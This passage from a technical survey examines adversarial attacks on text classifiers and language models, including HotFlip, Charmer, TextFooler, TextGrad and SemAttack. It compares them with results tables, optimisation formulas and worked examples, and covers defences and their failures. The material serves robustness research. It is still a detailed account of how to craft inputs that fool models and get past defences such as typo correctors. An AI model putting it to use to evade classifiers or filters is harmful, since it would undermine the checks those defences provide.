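| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

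At a 5% rate, character edits changed the continuations most and made the text hardest to predict. At 30%, they still changed the continuations most, but random tokens made the text harder to predict.

Equal rates also produce more character edits than word edits, as in the tests by Tao and colleagues. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one change (1 − 0.95⁵), while a 5% word rate changes only one word in twenty. Comparing typos at 5% with word edits at 30% is therefore fairer. There, typos did more harm than synonyms on both measures and less than random words. This suggests a misspelling disrupts GPT-2 more than a synonym does, though words without a synonym may have stayed unchanged.

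The study also tested subword edits that an attacker would choose. At random positions, a version of HotFlip used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them and kept the most harmful. For comparison, the researchers put random tokens at the same positions. At an edit rate of 5%, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 5.38 and the random ones raised it to 4.81. At 30%, the values were 11.03 and 8.52. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models, which include two small versions of Qwen2.5 from 2024.

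This experiment is cleaner than most comparisons between levels because only the replacement differs, while the position, level and number of edits stay the same. At a rate of 5%, the chosen tokens still did less damage than random typos, again because a 5% character rate affects many more words.

### Character noise in larger models

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested newer and larger models with far heavier noise. They wanted to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A student sees the usual question, but the model also receives the noise.

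Inserting one invisible character after each of the film review's 53 characters gives an edit distance of 53, compared with 31 for the paraphrase in the earlier example, yet the review looks the same on screen. Edit distance can overstate how much a text changes for the reader as badly as it understates the change from "Skip" to "See".

The study's main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With its step-by-step "thinking" mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the unchanged problems. It solved 91.4% when the researchers split the text into single-character tokens without adding anything, 43.4% when they inserted one invisible character after every original character, and 4.7% when they inserted two. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra characters rather than from splitting the words.

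The tokeniser still affects accuracy. When the researchers inserted one visible "A" in each place instead of an invisible character, accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than with two "A"s. The tokeniser had merged many of the single "A"s with neighbouring letters, so those letters no longer had their own tokens. Forcing it to keep every character separate removed this odd result.

Other models did much better. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the clean problems, 88.5% with one invisible character inserted in each place and 70.6% with three in each place. Llama 3 models could hardly handle the noise, and within each model family the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Giving Qwen3-30B one worked example of cleaning up the text raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

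These results make it unsafe to assume that ordinary typos harm a current model as much as they harm BERT. They don't show that a current model would resist Charmer, because Zhuo and colleagues inserted noise everywhere by a fixed rule instead of searching for the few edits that most affect the answer. They also tested only character noise, so the results don't show whether synonyms or paraphrases would do more damage to the same models.

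### Whether training at one level protects at another

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether training a model on typos also helps it resist synonyms. They trained five BERT models on SST-2 using reviews altered by Charmer, and five using reviews altered by TextGrad. Their training method, TRADES, rewards the right answer on the original review and penalises the model when its output changes on the altered version. The table gives average accuracy on unchanged reviews and the success rates of two attacks.

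| Training | Accuracy | Charmer, one edit | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer cut Charmer's success rate by more than two thirds but did not protect against TextFooler. Training with TextGrad helped against TextFooler but not against Charmer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that TextGrad training makes a model more vulnerable to character edits, but the evidence is weak. Charmer's success rate rose from 64.02% to 67.34%, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.87 points among the five models.

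Training against attacks also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, by 5.2 points with Charmer and 11.5 with TextGrad. Combining accuracy with the attack's success rate gives the share of all reviews that a model still gets right under attack. Against a one-character attack, this share was about 33% with standard training, 69% with Charmer training and 26% with TextGrad training. Against TextFooler, it was about 4% with either standard or Charmer training and 23% with TextGrad training.

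The table does not show that typos are easier to defend against than synonyms, because the character test was more lenient. It allowed one edit, while TextFooler could change many words. The models trained with Charmer also faced Charmer in the test, whereas those trained with TextGrad faced TextFooler. A different character attack, or Charmer with ten edits, would have been a harder test. The table gives stronger evidence that protection does not carry over between levels, since TextGrad training helped against TextFooler and Charmer training did not.

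The attacks' different effects on tokens may explain this. Training on Charmer's edits teaches the model to cope with broken words, while TextFooler usually gives it intact words that it has learned to connect with the wrong class. Steger and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they trained on random segmentations, which improved accuracy on keyboard errors but reduced it on contractions. Chen and colleagues likewise observe that most defences handle only one kind of change and that there is still no widely applicable defence.

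### Spelling correctors and their assumptions

Some defences clean up the input instead of changing the classifier's training data. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two on SST-2. One runs a typo-corrector on the text before passing it to BERT. The other, called robust encoding, groups words with similar spellings and gives the model the group instead of the exact word, so a typo often makes no difference.

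Both defences were designed for attackers who follow certain rules about which words and characters may change. The rules are meant to keep each word readable. The table shows how often Charmer succeeded with and without these rules.

| Defence | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Success within the rules | Success without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| Typo-corrector | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
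| Robust encoding | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

Robust encoding stopped almost every attack that followed the rules but none that ignored them, and it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. The typo-corrector was only a partial defence even against attacks that followed the rules. Without the rules, Charmer defeated it with an average of just 1.28 edits.

The rules make sense because an edit that makes a word unreadable may also remove the reason for the label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a review can keep its overall meaning even if one word is lost. That is true of many reviews, but not of "Skip the film", where losing the first word removes the verdict. The 100% success rates therefore show that the defences fail when their assumptions don't hold, but not how many of those failures involve texts that a person would still label the same way.

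## Choosing places and replacements in one optimisation problem

Most of the attacks described so far rank positions first and then look for replacements, so they can waste effort on positions where no replacement helps, or miss two edits that only work together. Joint optimisation chooses positions and replacements at once, using one score and one budget. Researchers have set this problem up in two ways. One treats an attack as a set of positions, which lets them prove how close greedy search comes to the best set. The other turns each yes-or-no choice into a probability, which the attacker adjusts with gradients.

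### An attack as a set of positions

The first formulation comes from *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. Lei and colleagues number the options for each word: 0 keeps the word, 1 is its first candidate, 2 is its second, and so on. A list l of these numbers describes a whole attack. With a budget of m edits, the attacker wants

max C_y(T_l(x)), with at most m non-zero numbers in l

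where T_l(x) is the changed text and C_y is the model's output for the wrong class y. They then define a score for a set of positions S:

f(S) = the highest C_y that edits inside S can reach

The task is now to find the best set S of at most m positions. The value f(S) already assumes the best combination of replacements at those positions, so computing it exactly can take many queries. Four positions with five candidates each have 6^4 = 1,296 combinations, because each position can also be left unchanged.

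Lei and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the text. Their proof uses subset sum, the puzzle of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the target 16. In the matching attack, the four words of a text carry these numbers, and each word has one candidate replacement, which carries 0. The score is highest when the total is 16, so the best attack replaces the word that carries 12 and keeps the other three. An algorithm that always found the best attack could solve every puzzle of this kind. The problem is therefore hard even without a neural network, when the score is just the distance from a target number.

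### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search does provably well if f is submodular, meaning that an edit never adds more after other edits than it would have added before them. Formally, for all sets X and Y with X inside Y, and every position i outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

The next table gives an invented example with three editable words, A, B and C.

| Words edited | Rise in the wrong class's probability |
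|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 |

Editing B adds 0.25 on its own but only 0.10 after A. No edit in the table adds more after another edit than it does alone, so the function is submodular. With a budget of two edits, greedy search picks A first and ends at 0.40, although B and C together would reach 0.50.

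If a function is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise. Here, adding positions to S never lowers the function, because the attacker may leave any of them unchanged.

However, the guarantee applies to the score and doesn't ensure that the label changes, which is what the attacker needs. Suppose a two-class model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.10, and the best permitted edits would raise it to 0.70. The guarantee covers 63% of that 0.60 rise, which brings the probability to 0.48, too low to change the label. The guarantee also assumes that each round uses the best replacements for the whole set, whereas ordinary greedy search keeps the replacements it has already made.

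### What the classifier has to look like

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network, which passes filters over short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response and adds these up with weights. The second is a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state after each word.

| Network | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | No softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) and no dropout (random switching-off of units) |
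| | Windows don't overlap |
| | No negative weights on the filters' responses |
| | No candidate lowers any filter's response |
| Recurrent | The hidden state is a single number |
| | The weights on the hidden state are positive |
| | The activation function never falls and never gets steeper |

These conditions produce diminishing returns. Once one word triggers a strong response in a filter, another word adds something only if it triggers a stronger one. In the recurrent network, the activation function flattens out, so each further increase in its input has less effect.

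Real classifiers rarely meet the conditions. A useful candidate replacement often raises some filters' responses and lowers others. The common activation functions ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all get steeper over part of their range. In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 512 hidden units and a convolutional network that kept dropout switched on, so the guarantee covers neither.

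The convolutional result also needs a condition that the theorem leaves out, namely that each word has only one candidate. Consider a network with three filters whose responses all start at 0, and whose output is the sum of the three strongest responses. The words have these candidates:

| Word | Candidate | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First | Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
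| Second | R | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | T | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This network meets all the stated conditions. Replacing the first word with P gives an output of 2. Editing the third word as well still gives 2, and so does editing the first and second. But editing all three gives 3, because R and T now cover the first two filters and the first word can switch to Q. The third word therefore adds nothing after the first word but adds 1 after the first and second, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The proof wrongly treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences. The recurrent result doesn't have this problem, because with a single hidden number each word has one candidate that is best whatever the other words are.

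The example also shows why an attacker might want to choose jointly. The best replacement for the first word switches from P to Q once the other two words change.

### Transformers and the local-search bound

Transformers such as BERT are much further from meeting these conditions. Attention makes the effect of each token depend on the others, each token has hundreds of internal numbers instead of one, and the weights include both positive and negative values.

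Softmax can make an edit's effect depend on the other edits even when the words don't interact. Suppose the wrong class's logit starts 4 below the right class's, and each of four edits narrows the gap by 1. The wrong class's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, so each edit adds more than the one before. An attacker can avoid this by scoring edits with logits instead of probabilities.

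Liu and colleagues measured the effect on BERT in the case mentioned earlier, where one substitution raised the wrong answer's probability by 63% more once "cinema" was in the text. Converting their four probabilities to logits reduces the difference to 45%. Softmax therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest is a real interaction between the two words.

Their wider check covered 100 news articles with a convolutional network, 100 short film reviews with a bidirectional LSTM, and 100 long film reviews with BERT. Only one of the 300 cases was submodular, and it was a short review. None of the news articles was, although the victim model was the same general type of network as in the convolutional theorem. The check used probabilities, so softmax alone may have caused some of these failures of submodularity.

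Liu and colleagues then prove a bound that doesn't require submodularity. It applies to any local optimum, a set of replacements that no single addition, removal or exchange can improve. Their local search stops at such a set if it hasn't already fooled the model. If S is the local optimum, C the best possible set and V the set of all candidates, then

2f(S) + f(V∖S) ≥ f(C) + ξλ

Here f scores sets of replacements instead of sets of positions. λ compares the separate gains of two edits with their joint gain, using the pair whose joint gain is largest relative to their separate gains. It is negative if at least one pair of edits reinforce each other. ξ is a count that grows with the number of candidates and edits. The term f(V∖S) is zero if any word has more than two candidates, because V∖S would then contain two replacements for the same word. For a submodular function, the local optimum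 therefore reaches at least half of the best score.

Even a small departure from submodularity can make the bound useless. Suppose a text has 20 words with five candidates each, and S and C have three edits each and none in common. Then ξ is 288. If one pair of edits gains 0.01 more together than separately, the right-hand side falls by 2.88. Since f is a probability and can't exceed 1, the inequality then holds for any S.

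Liu and colleagues tested the bound on one film review by trying every possible changed text. The bound was very close to 0.5, and the local search nearly reached the true optimum. We can't tell from one review how often the bound is this informative.

Greedy search does well in practice even though its guarantee doesn't apply. With the same HowNet candidates, the local search had a higher success rate than full greedy search in all six tests, but only by 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points. The largest gap was on long film reviews with BERT, where the local search reached 94.16% and greedy search 91.21%.

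### A linear shortcut

The joint problem becomes easy if the attacker assumes that the model's output changes linearly, because the effect of several edits is then the sum of their separate effects. The attacker can use the gradient to pick the best candidate at each position, then keep the m positions with the largest effects. This gives the best answer to the simplified problem.

Lei and colleagues compared this shortcut with greedy search and with a mixture of the two. The mixture uses gradients to pick five words, then tests combinations of replacements for them. The table gives success rates against the convolutional network when each method could change up to 20% of the words.

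| Texts | Linear shortcut | Greedy search | Gradient choice of words, combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The shortcut does badly because synonyms can lie far apart in the embedding space, and a linear forecast is unreliable over such distances. Lei and colleagues attribute part of the mixture's lead to dropout, which made the network's output slightly random. That noise could hide the gain from one edit more easily than the gain from five, so the lead may not come entirely from choosing several replacements together.

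### From yes-or-no choices to probabilities

The second formulation also uses gradients, but computes them many times, on different changed texts. GBDA, an attack from 2021, gives each position a probability for every token in the victim model's vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities with gradients and then draws changed texts from them. It doesn't choose positions in a separate step or set a fixed limit on edits. Instead, it adds penalties for poor fluency and for drifting from the original meaning.

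BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so GBDA has to adjust around 600,000 probabilities for a text of 20 tokens. Its fluency penalty also requires a language model with the same vocabulary as the victim. GBDA's published code includes one only for BERT, so Hou and colleagues could not run the attack on their other two victim models. On short film reviews, GBDA took 11.44 seconds per text, while their own attack, TextGrad, took 3.65 seconds.

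TextGrad has far fewer variables to adjust because it starts from a short list of candidates for each token. It runs the original text through a masked language model once, without hiding any words, and takes the top predictions at each position. Filters remove stop words, known antonyms and pieces of words. With 50 candidates per token, a text of 20 tokens has 1,020 variables.

### TextGrad step by step

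*Variables.* The site variable z_i is 1 if the attack changes token i and 0 if it doesn't. The replacement variable u_ij is 1 if candidate j is the choice for token i. The token at position i of the changed text is

x′_i = (1 − z_i) x_i + z_i Σ_j u_ij s_ij

where x_i is the original token and s_ij is its jth candidate. The budget requires Σ z_i ≤ k, and each token must have exactly one chosen candidate, so Σ_j u_ij = 1.

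TextGrad relaxes the problem by letting every variable take any value between 0 and 1, while keeping both constraints on their sums. The values act as probabilities, so a z_i of 0.4 means that the attack changes token i in 40% of the texts it draws.

*Attack loss.* With Z for the logits and t for the class that the model gave the original text, the loss is

ℓ_attack = max{ Z_t(x′) − max Z_c(x′), 0 }

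where the inner maximum runs over the other classes c. The loss reaches zero when the answer changes, and from then on only fluency counts.

*Fluency term.* A masked language model supplies a loss M for each token, which is high if the token fits its context badly. TextGrad adds

ℓ_fluency = Σ_i z_i Σ_j u_ij [M(s_ij) − M(x_i)]

This is a sum of separate costs, so it can't register that two replacements sound wrong together.

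In each round, TextGrad draws 20 texts from the current probabilities, computes the gradient on each and averages the results. The model's input is therefore always a real text rather than a blend of several words.

The formula for x′ shows how the two choices affect each other. Token numbers have no meaningful order, so the gradient has to run through the embeddings. If the program blends embeddings in the same way as the formula, the gradients for one sampled text are

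∂ℓ/∂z_i = g_i · (e(s) − e(x_i))

∂ℓ/∂u_ij = z_i g_i · e(s_ij)

where g_i is the gradient at the embedding of position i, e(·) is a token's embedding and s is the candidate drawn there. The first line is essentially HotFlip's estimate for a swap, so a position looks only as good as the candidate drawn for it. The second line contains z_i, so a sample that leaves a position alone provides no information about the candidates there.

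In each projected gradient step, TextGrad moves z and u against their average gradients and then projects them onto the nearest values within the limits. It takes 20 steps, which require 400 forward and backward passes.

*Final choice.* It then draws 20 texts and, from those that fool the model, keeps the most fluent, as measured by GPT-2's perplexity. If none succeeds, it restarts from different values, up to ten times. On average, it restarted about 1.6 to 1.8 times.

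### One update on three tokens

Suppose a classifier labels "painfully slow film" negative, each word is one token, and the budget is k = 1. All the numbers are invented. Each word has two candidates, each with a starting probability of 0.5.

| | painfully | slow | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | achingly, terribly | sluggish, gradual | picture, movie |
| z before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average gradient for z | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
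| z after the step | 1.04 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| z after projection | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |

One of the 20 sampled texts might be "achingly slow film". If its logits are 1.8 for negative and 0.6 for positive, its attack loss is 1.2. Suppose the average over all 20 texts, including the fluency term, gives the gradients in the table.

TextGrad scales the gradient for z to length 1 and uses a step size of 0.8. For "painfully", the new value is 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 1.04. Two of the three values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and cutting them back to 1 and 0 would leave a sum of 1.20, which exceeds the budget. The projection therefore subtracts the same amount, here 0.12, from every value before cutting, which brings the sum to 0.92 + 0 + 0.08 = 1.

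The candidates' weights change in the same round. If the gradient for "achingly" is −0.70 and that for "terribly" is 0.10, the step moves their weights from 0.50 each to 1.06 and 0.42. Subtracting 0.24 from both gives 0.82 and 0.18, which add up to 1.

The update raised the chance that a sampled text contains "achingly" from 20% (0.40 × 0.50) to 75% (0.92 × 0.82). It made both the position and the replacement more likely at the same time, without a separate ranking.

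The budget, however, limits only the average number of edits. TextGrad draws each z_i independently, so about a quarter of the texts drawn before the update would have two or three edits. The attack stays strictly within the limit only if the program rejects these texts.

### TextGrad's results

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy search that used the same source of candidates. This search follows a fixed ranking, so it is not a full greedy search. They also ran HotFlip with these candidates and tested TextGrad without some of its parts. The table gives success rates (%) against BERT when at most 25% of the words could be changed.

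| Texts | HotFlip | Fixed ranking | TextGrad | TextGrad without restarts | TextGrad without restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 56.07 | 87.79 | 93.51 | 90.27 | 78.30 |
| MNLI (inference) | 54.44 | 88.17 | 94.08 | 91.90 | 85.44 |
| RTE (inference) | 45.51 | 60.67 | 71.91 | 67.42 | 58.99 |
| QNLI (inference) | 48.07 | 67.95 | 70.48 | 65.26 | 55.05 |
| AG News | 49.27 | 60.35 | 74.51 | 68.87 | 54.23 |

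The full version of TextGrad beat the fixed ranking on all five datasets, both against BERT and against two other models from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The margins ranged from 2.5 to 14.2 points. Its texts were also more fluent. On SST-2 with BERT, their average perplexity was 266, compared with 428 for the fixed ranking. Part of that difference must come from the final step, which picks the most fluent of several successful texts.

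On RTE, TextGrad beat the fixed ranking by 9 to 16 points against six versions of BERT trained with other researchers' methods to resist attacks. GBDA did slightly better than TextGrad against two of the six, but it had no fixed limit on edits. BBA, an attack that needs no gradients, was also marginally ahead of TextGrad against ordinary BERT on AG News, at 74.70%.

TextGrad needs gradients only from the model it attacks directly, so an attacker could build texts on one model and try them on another. On SST-2, this lowered the success rate from over 93% to between 50% and 65%. TextGrad still had a higher success rate than the fixed ranking in four of the six pairings of models.

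The next table shows how the edit limit affects success against BERT on SST-2, in per cent.

| Words that may change | Fixed ranking | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.04 | 31.56 |
| 10% | 49.23 | 56.78 |
| 15% | 68.46 | 77.73 |
| 20% | 80.84 | 88.74 |
| 25% | 87.79 | 93.51 |
| 30% | 90.07 | 95.81 |

TextGrad's lead is largest at the 5% limit, as one would expect if joint choice makes better use of a few edits. But many of these reviews have fewer than 20 words, so 5% of their length is less than one word. The result at this limit therefore depends on how each program rounds, and on whether TextGrad rejects sampled texts with too many edits. Its lead of 6 to 9 points at the higher limits is more reliable.

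These rates count every text that fools the model, valid or not. In the small human check described earlier, annotators gave most of TextGrad's film-review texts the opposite label.

### Whether joint choice is what helps

The ablations suggest that the joint formulation does not account for most of TextGrad's advantage over the fixed ranking. Without restarts, TextGrad fell behind the ranking on QNLI. Without restarts or sampling, it still optimised positions and replacements together but fell behind on all five datasets, so joint optimisation alone is not enough to beat a simple ranking.

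Gradients alone don't explain the results either, because HotFlip had gradients and the same candidates but did far worse than the fixed ranking, which had neither gradients nor joint choice. TextGrad seems to gain from using gradients repeatedly on many sampled texts and then testing up to 20 finished texts per run. Some of this gain comes from searching more. Hou and colleagues allowed the attacks without gradients up to 2,000 queries, but a fixed ranking stops at the end of its list even if queries remain.

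A stronger baseline would probably have narrowed the gap. Full greedy search already chooses the place and the replacement together, one edit at a time. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, it beat a fixed ranking by up to 25 points without gradients.

The local search by Liu and colleagues offers a cleaner test because it also needs no gradients and keeps TextFooler's candidates and constraints. It raised TextFooler's success rate by 4.7 to 14.4 percentage points in six tests, which is good evidence that ranking positions before choosing replacements misses some successful attacks. But it beat full greedy search by at most 3 points in their other tests, so most of the benefit probably comes from choosing each edit's position and replacement together, and less from planning several edits together or undoing some.

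TextGrad's lead also depends on the test conditions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reran TextGrad with its default settings. The table shows their results and the original ones for attacks on BERT, in per cent.

| Texts | Original study: TextFooler, TextGrad | Later study: TextFooler, TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.84, 93.51 | 95.16, 94.04 |
| MNLI | 74.82, 94.08 | 92.26, 93.69 |
| RTE | 59.55, 71.91 | 79.60, 81.77 |
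| QNLI | 53.55, 70.48 | 80.64, 77.35 |
| AG News | 59.43, 74.51 | 78.98, 85.85 |

In the later study, TextGrad's lead of 11 to 19 points shrank to 7 points or less, and TextFooler was ahead on two datasets. The most likely reason is that the original study limited every attack except GBDA to changing 25% of the words, while the later one left TextFooler at its defaults. The two studies also used different fine-tuned versions of BERT. If the edit limit is the reason, TextGrad's advantage is that it achieves more with a restricted number of edits, and this advantage largely disappears when a simpler attack can change any number of words.

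Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried replacing greedy search with projected gradients in Charmer, their character attack, and report that these versions did worse. The same may not be true of word attacks, because gradients in a subword model are a poorer guide to character edits than to word edits, as explained in the discussion of HotFlip.

There is little evidence from newer models. None of these tests of TextGrad used a victim model more recent than 2019, and the Llama 2 tests of Charmer included neither TextGrad nor GBDA. The closest recent result is PivotAttack's mostly small lead over an attack that scores words separately, but PivotAttack chooses only the positions as a group, not the replacements.

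A direct test of joint selection would fix TextGrad's site variables in advance with an ordinary importance ranking, then use the same gradients, samples and restarts to choose the replacements. The gap between this version and the full attack would measure the value of choosing positions and replacements together. Hou and colleagues tested the restarts and the sampling but did not make this comparison.

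## Whether one optimisation problem can cover every level

The attacks in the last section choose positions and replacements together, but a person decides beforehand whether they edit characters, tokens, words or sentences. A fully unified attack would choose this level as well. For the film review, it would compare "flim", "movie" and an added sentence directly and make whichever change worked best.

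TextAttack describes 24 published attacks using the same four components, but it doesn't cover every level with one optimisation problem. An example command in its documentation specifies WordNet synonyms, an edit distance of at most 12, at most 75% of the words changed, and greedy search. The search then selects which synonym goes where, but it can't try a typo or a paraphrase because the user has already limited the changes to synonyms.

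The library lets a user pool several operations. Its version of DeepWordBug combines four kinds of character edit, and a user could pool typos and synonyms in the same way. But the constraints would still only accept or reject each text, and the search would choose the accepted text with the largest effect on the victim model, even if another was nearly as effective and much easier to read. A shared description makes attacks easier to build and compare, but a unified method also needs a rule for choosing between levels.

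### The argument in four premises

The case for a single optimisation problem rests on four premises:

1. Edits at every level can go into one candidate set.
2. One cost can measure all of them.
3. One objective can score all of them.
4. A solver can search the set well enough.

If all four hold, the attacker can look for

max g(x′) − λ c(x, x′), over all x′ in the candidate set

where g is the gain (the fall in the probability of the right answer), c is the cost of turning x into x′, and λ is the price of one unit of cost.

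### One candidate set

Every edit turns one text into another, so a program can list the results of edits at every level together. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* defines its problem for a list of features, which may be characters, words, phrases or sentences. But each list holds only one kind of feature, and a mixed list would contain edits that can't be combined. If a paraphrase turns "Skip the film" into "Don't bother watching it", the attack can no longer misspell "film". An attack can avoid this problem by listing its candidates again after every edit.

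Making the list complete is harder. The 220-word review in the earlier example has about 2,400 character positions, which allow about 168,000 single edits with an alphabet of 70. It has at most 11,000 word replacements, and 165 rewritten sentences if a program writes 15 versions of each sentence. A search that tested candidates at random would use about 94% of its queries on character edits. The list would also omit any sentence rewrites the program did not generate.

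So a single set of candidate edits can include every level, but the best edit in it is only the best of those the programs proposed. A tester looking for failures can accept this limit, but searching the set isn't enough to show that no paraphrase would fool the model.

### One cost

An edit can be small by one of the usual measures of change and large by another, so the choice of measure can determine the level at which the attacker edits. Suppose a classifier gives the film review a 0.85 probability of being negative, and the attacker has three possible edits. The edit distances in this example are exact, but the gains and the rises in perplexity are invented. The penalty is 0.02 for each character edit or 0.005 for each point of perplexity, and the last column adds half of each penalty.

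| Edit | Gain | Edit distance | Rise in perplexity | Score with edit distance | Score with perplexity | Score with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flim" for "film" | 0.22 | 2 | 60 | 0.180 | −0.080 | 0.050 |
| "movie" for "film" | 0.24 | 5 | 5 | 0.140 | 0.215 | 0.178 |
| "I saw it on a Tuesday." added | 0.40 | 23 | 10 | −0.060 | 0.350 | 0.145 |

The victim model responds the same way each time, but the typo is best when the penalty is edit distance, the added sentence when it is perplexity, and the synonym when it is half edit distance and half perplexity.

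The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. If the attacker keeps edit distance but sets the penalty below about 0.0086 per character, the added sentence ranks above the typo. The synonym never ranks first under edit distance, whatever the penalty. A finding that the search favoured typos may therefore reflect a penalty that the researchers chose before the search began.

Human judgement could provide the missing scale, with the share of readers who reject a text serving as the penalty at any level. In the robustness tests by Chen, Gao and colleagues, annotators accepted far more of the texts with typos than of those with synonyms or new sentence structures. But a search tests far too many texts for people to read, so it would need a model that predicts their judgements. The attacker also has to decide whether to ask readers about meaning or suspicion, because few would say that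 "flim" changes the meaning of a text but many would find it suspicious.

The other option is to keep several measures of how much the text changes. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, reports the share of characters changed and a similarity score for attacks at different levels. TextFooler changed 7.6% of the characters with a similarity of 0.989, and BERT-Attack changed 13.6% with a similarity of 0.983. A sentence-level attack that rewrites the style altered the surface of the text more.

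A search could likewise return every text that no other text beats on gain and on all the costs. In the example, it would return all three edits, because the typo has the smallest edit distance, the synonym the smallest rise in perplexity and the added sentence the largest gain. A person would still have to choose the level.

The attacker can define a single cost function once they have stated what the text is for. The texts alone don't determine that function, which makes this premise the weakest of the four.

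### One objective

The victim model gives an output for any text, so an attack can score both typos and paraphrases by the probability the model gives the right answer. This score is valid only if the edit hasn't changed the right answer. If an edit turned a negative review into "See the film", even a perfect classifier would give the new text a low probability of being negative, and the search would count that as a large gain.

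Pooling the levels makes this worse. If the checks on paraphrases are looser than those on synonyms, more of the paraphrases that pass will have changed the label, and these will tend to have the largest gains. The search will then favour paraphrases because their constraints are weaker, even if the victim model correctly classifies paraphrases that preserve the label. One objective can work across levels, but only if the constraints are equally strict at each, which in practice again requires a common scale for changes at different levels.

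### A good enough solver

The greedy guarantee in the last section assumes that every edit uses one unit of the budget, so it doesn't apply when edits use different amounts.

Suppose the attacker is allowed 23 character edits on the film review and first makes the change with the highest gain per character. That is "flim", with 0.11 per character, compared with 0.05 for "movie" and 0.02 for the added sentence. The remaining 21 character edits are too few for the added sentence, and "movie" would replace the word the attacker has already misspelled. The search ends with a gain of 0.22, although the added sentence alone would have gained 0.40 and changed the answer. Choosing the change with the largest total gain first works here, but it would fail on a text where several short changes together gain more than one long change.

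Gradients don't solve the problem either. TextGrad needs a fixed list of tokens with candidate replacements for each, and a paraphrase changes the number of tokens.

An attack can be useful without finding the best text. A fair test of a pooled search is whether it finds more valid adversarial texts than separate attacks at each level, run one after another with the same total number of queries. None of the studies below makes that comparison.

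### What the existing attacks choose

TextBugger mixes character and word edits on a small scale, and five other attacks go further. Lei and colleagues paraphrase sentences and then words. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) writes an extra sentence and can alter it at word or sentence level. *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) introduces MAYA, which compares words, phrases and whole sentences. SemAttack, by Wang and colleagues, puts typos and synonyms in one set. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) has a different task, attacking models that rank search results, but its search covers most of the choices.

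| Attack | Levels | Chosen by the search | Fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Sentence, word | Where and how, within each level | Sentences come first, and each level has its own limit |
| T3 | Word or sentence, inside one added sentence | How | What, where, and the weight on the size of the change |
| MAYA | Word, phrase, sentence | What, where, how and the order of edits | No character edits, a cap on modifications, a preference for paraphrases |
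| SemAttack | Character, word | What, where and how | The sources of candidates and the weight on the size of the change |
| Ranking attack | Word, phrase, sentence | What, where and the order of edits | How: an existing method for each level |

None of the five searches typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences together.

The ranking attack uses two programs. The first marks weak positions in a document and assigns each one a level. Existing single-level attacks then generate the changes, and the second program adds them one at a time until the number of altered words reaches a limit. The attack therefore measures changes at every level by the number of words altered. This makes sense for words and phrases, but it would count a typo the same as replacing the whole word.

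SemAttack gets a common cost by treating every edit as a replacement for a token. It minimises

‖e*‖ + c × g(x′)

where e* is the shift in the tokens' embeddings, g here is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, and c sets the balance. After each gradient step, the attack swaps each token for the permitted candidate nearest to its shifted embedding. BERT's accuracy on five-star Yelp ratings fell from 70.6% to 2.4%, with fewer than 5% of the words changed. With typos alone, the attack succeeded on only 42.4% of the reviews, so the other candidates clearly mattered. But the cost is a distance inside the victim model, which may not match how large a change looks to a reader. It also has no value for an added sentence, because there is no original embedding to measure from.

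### Sentences first, then words

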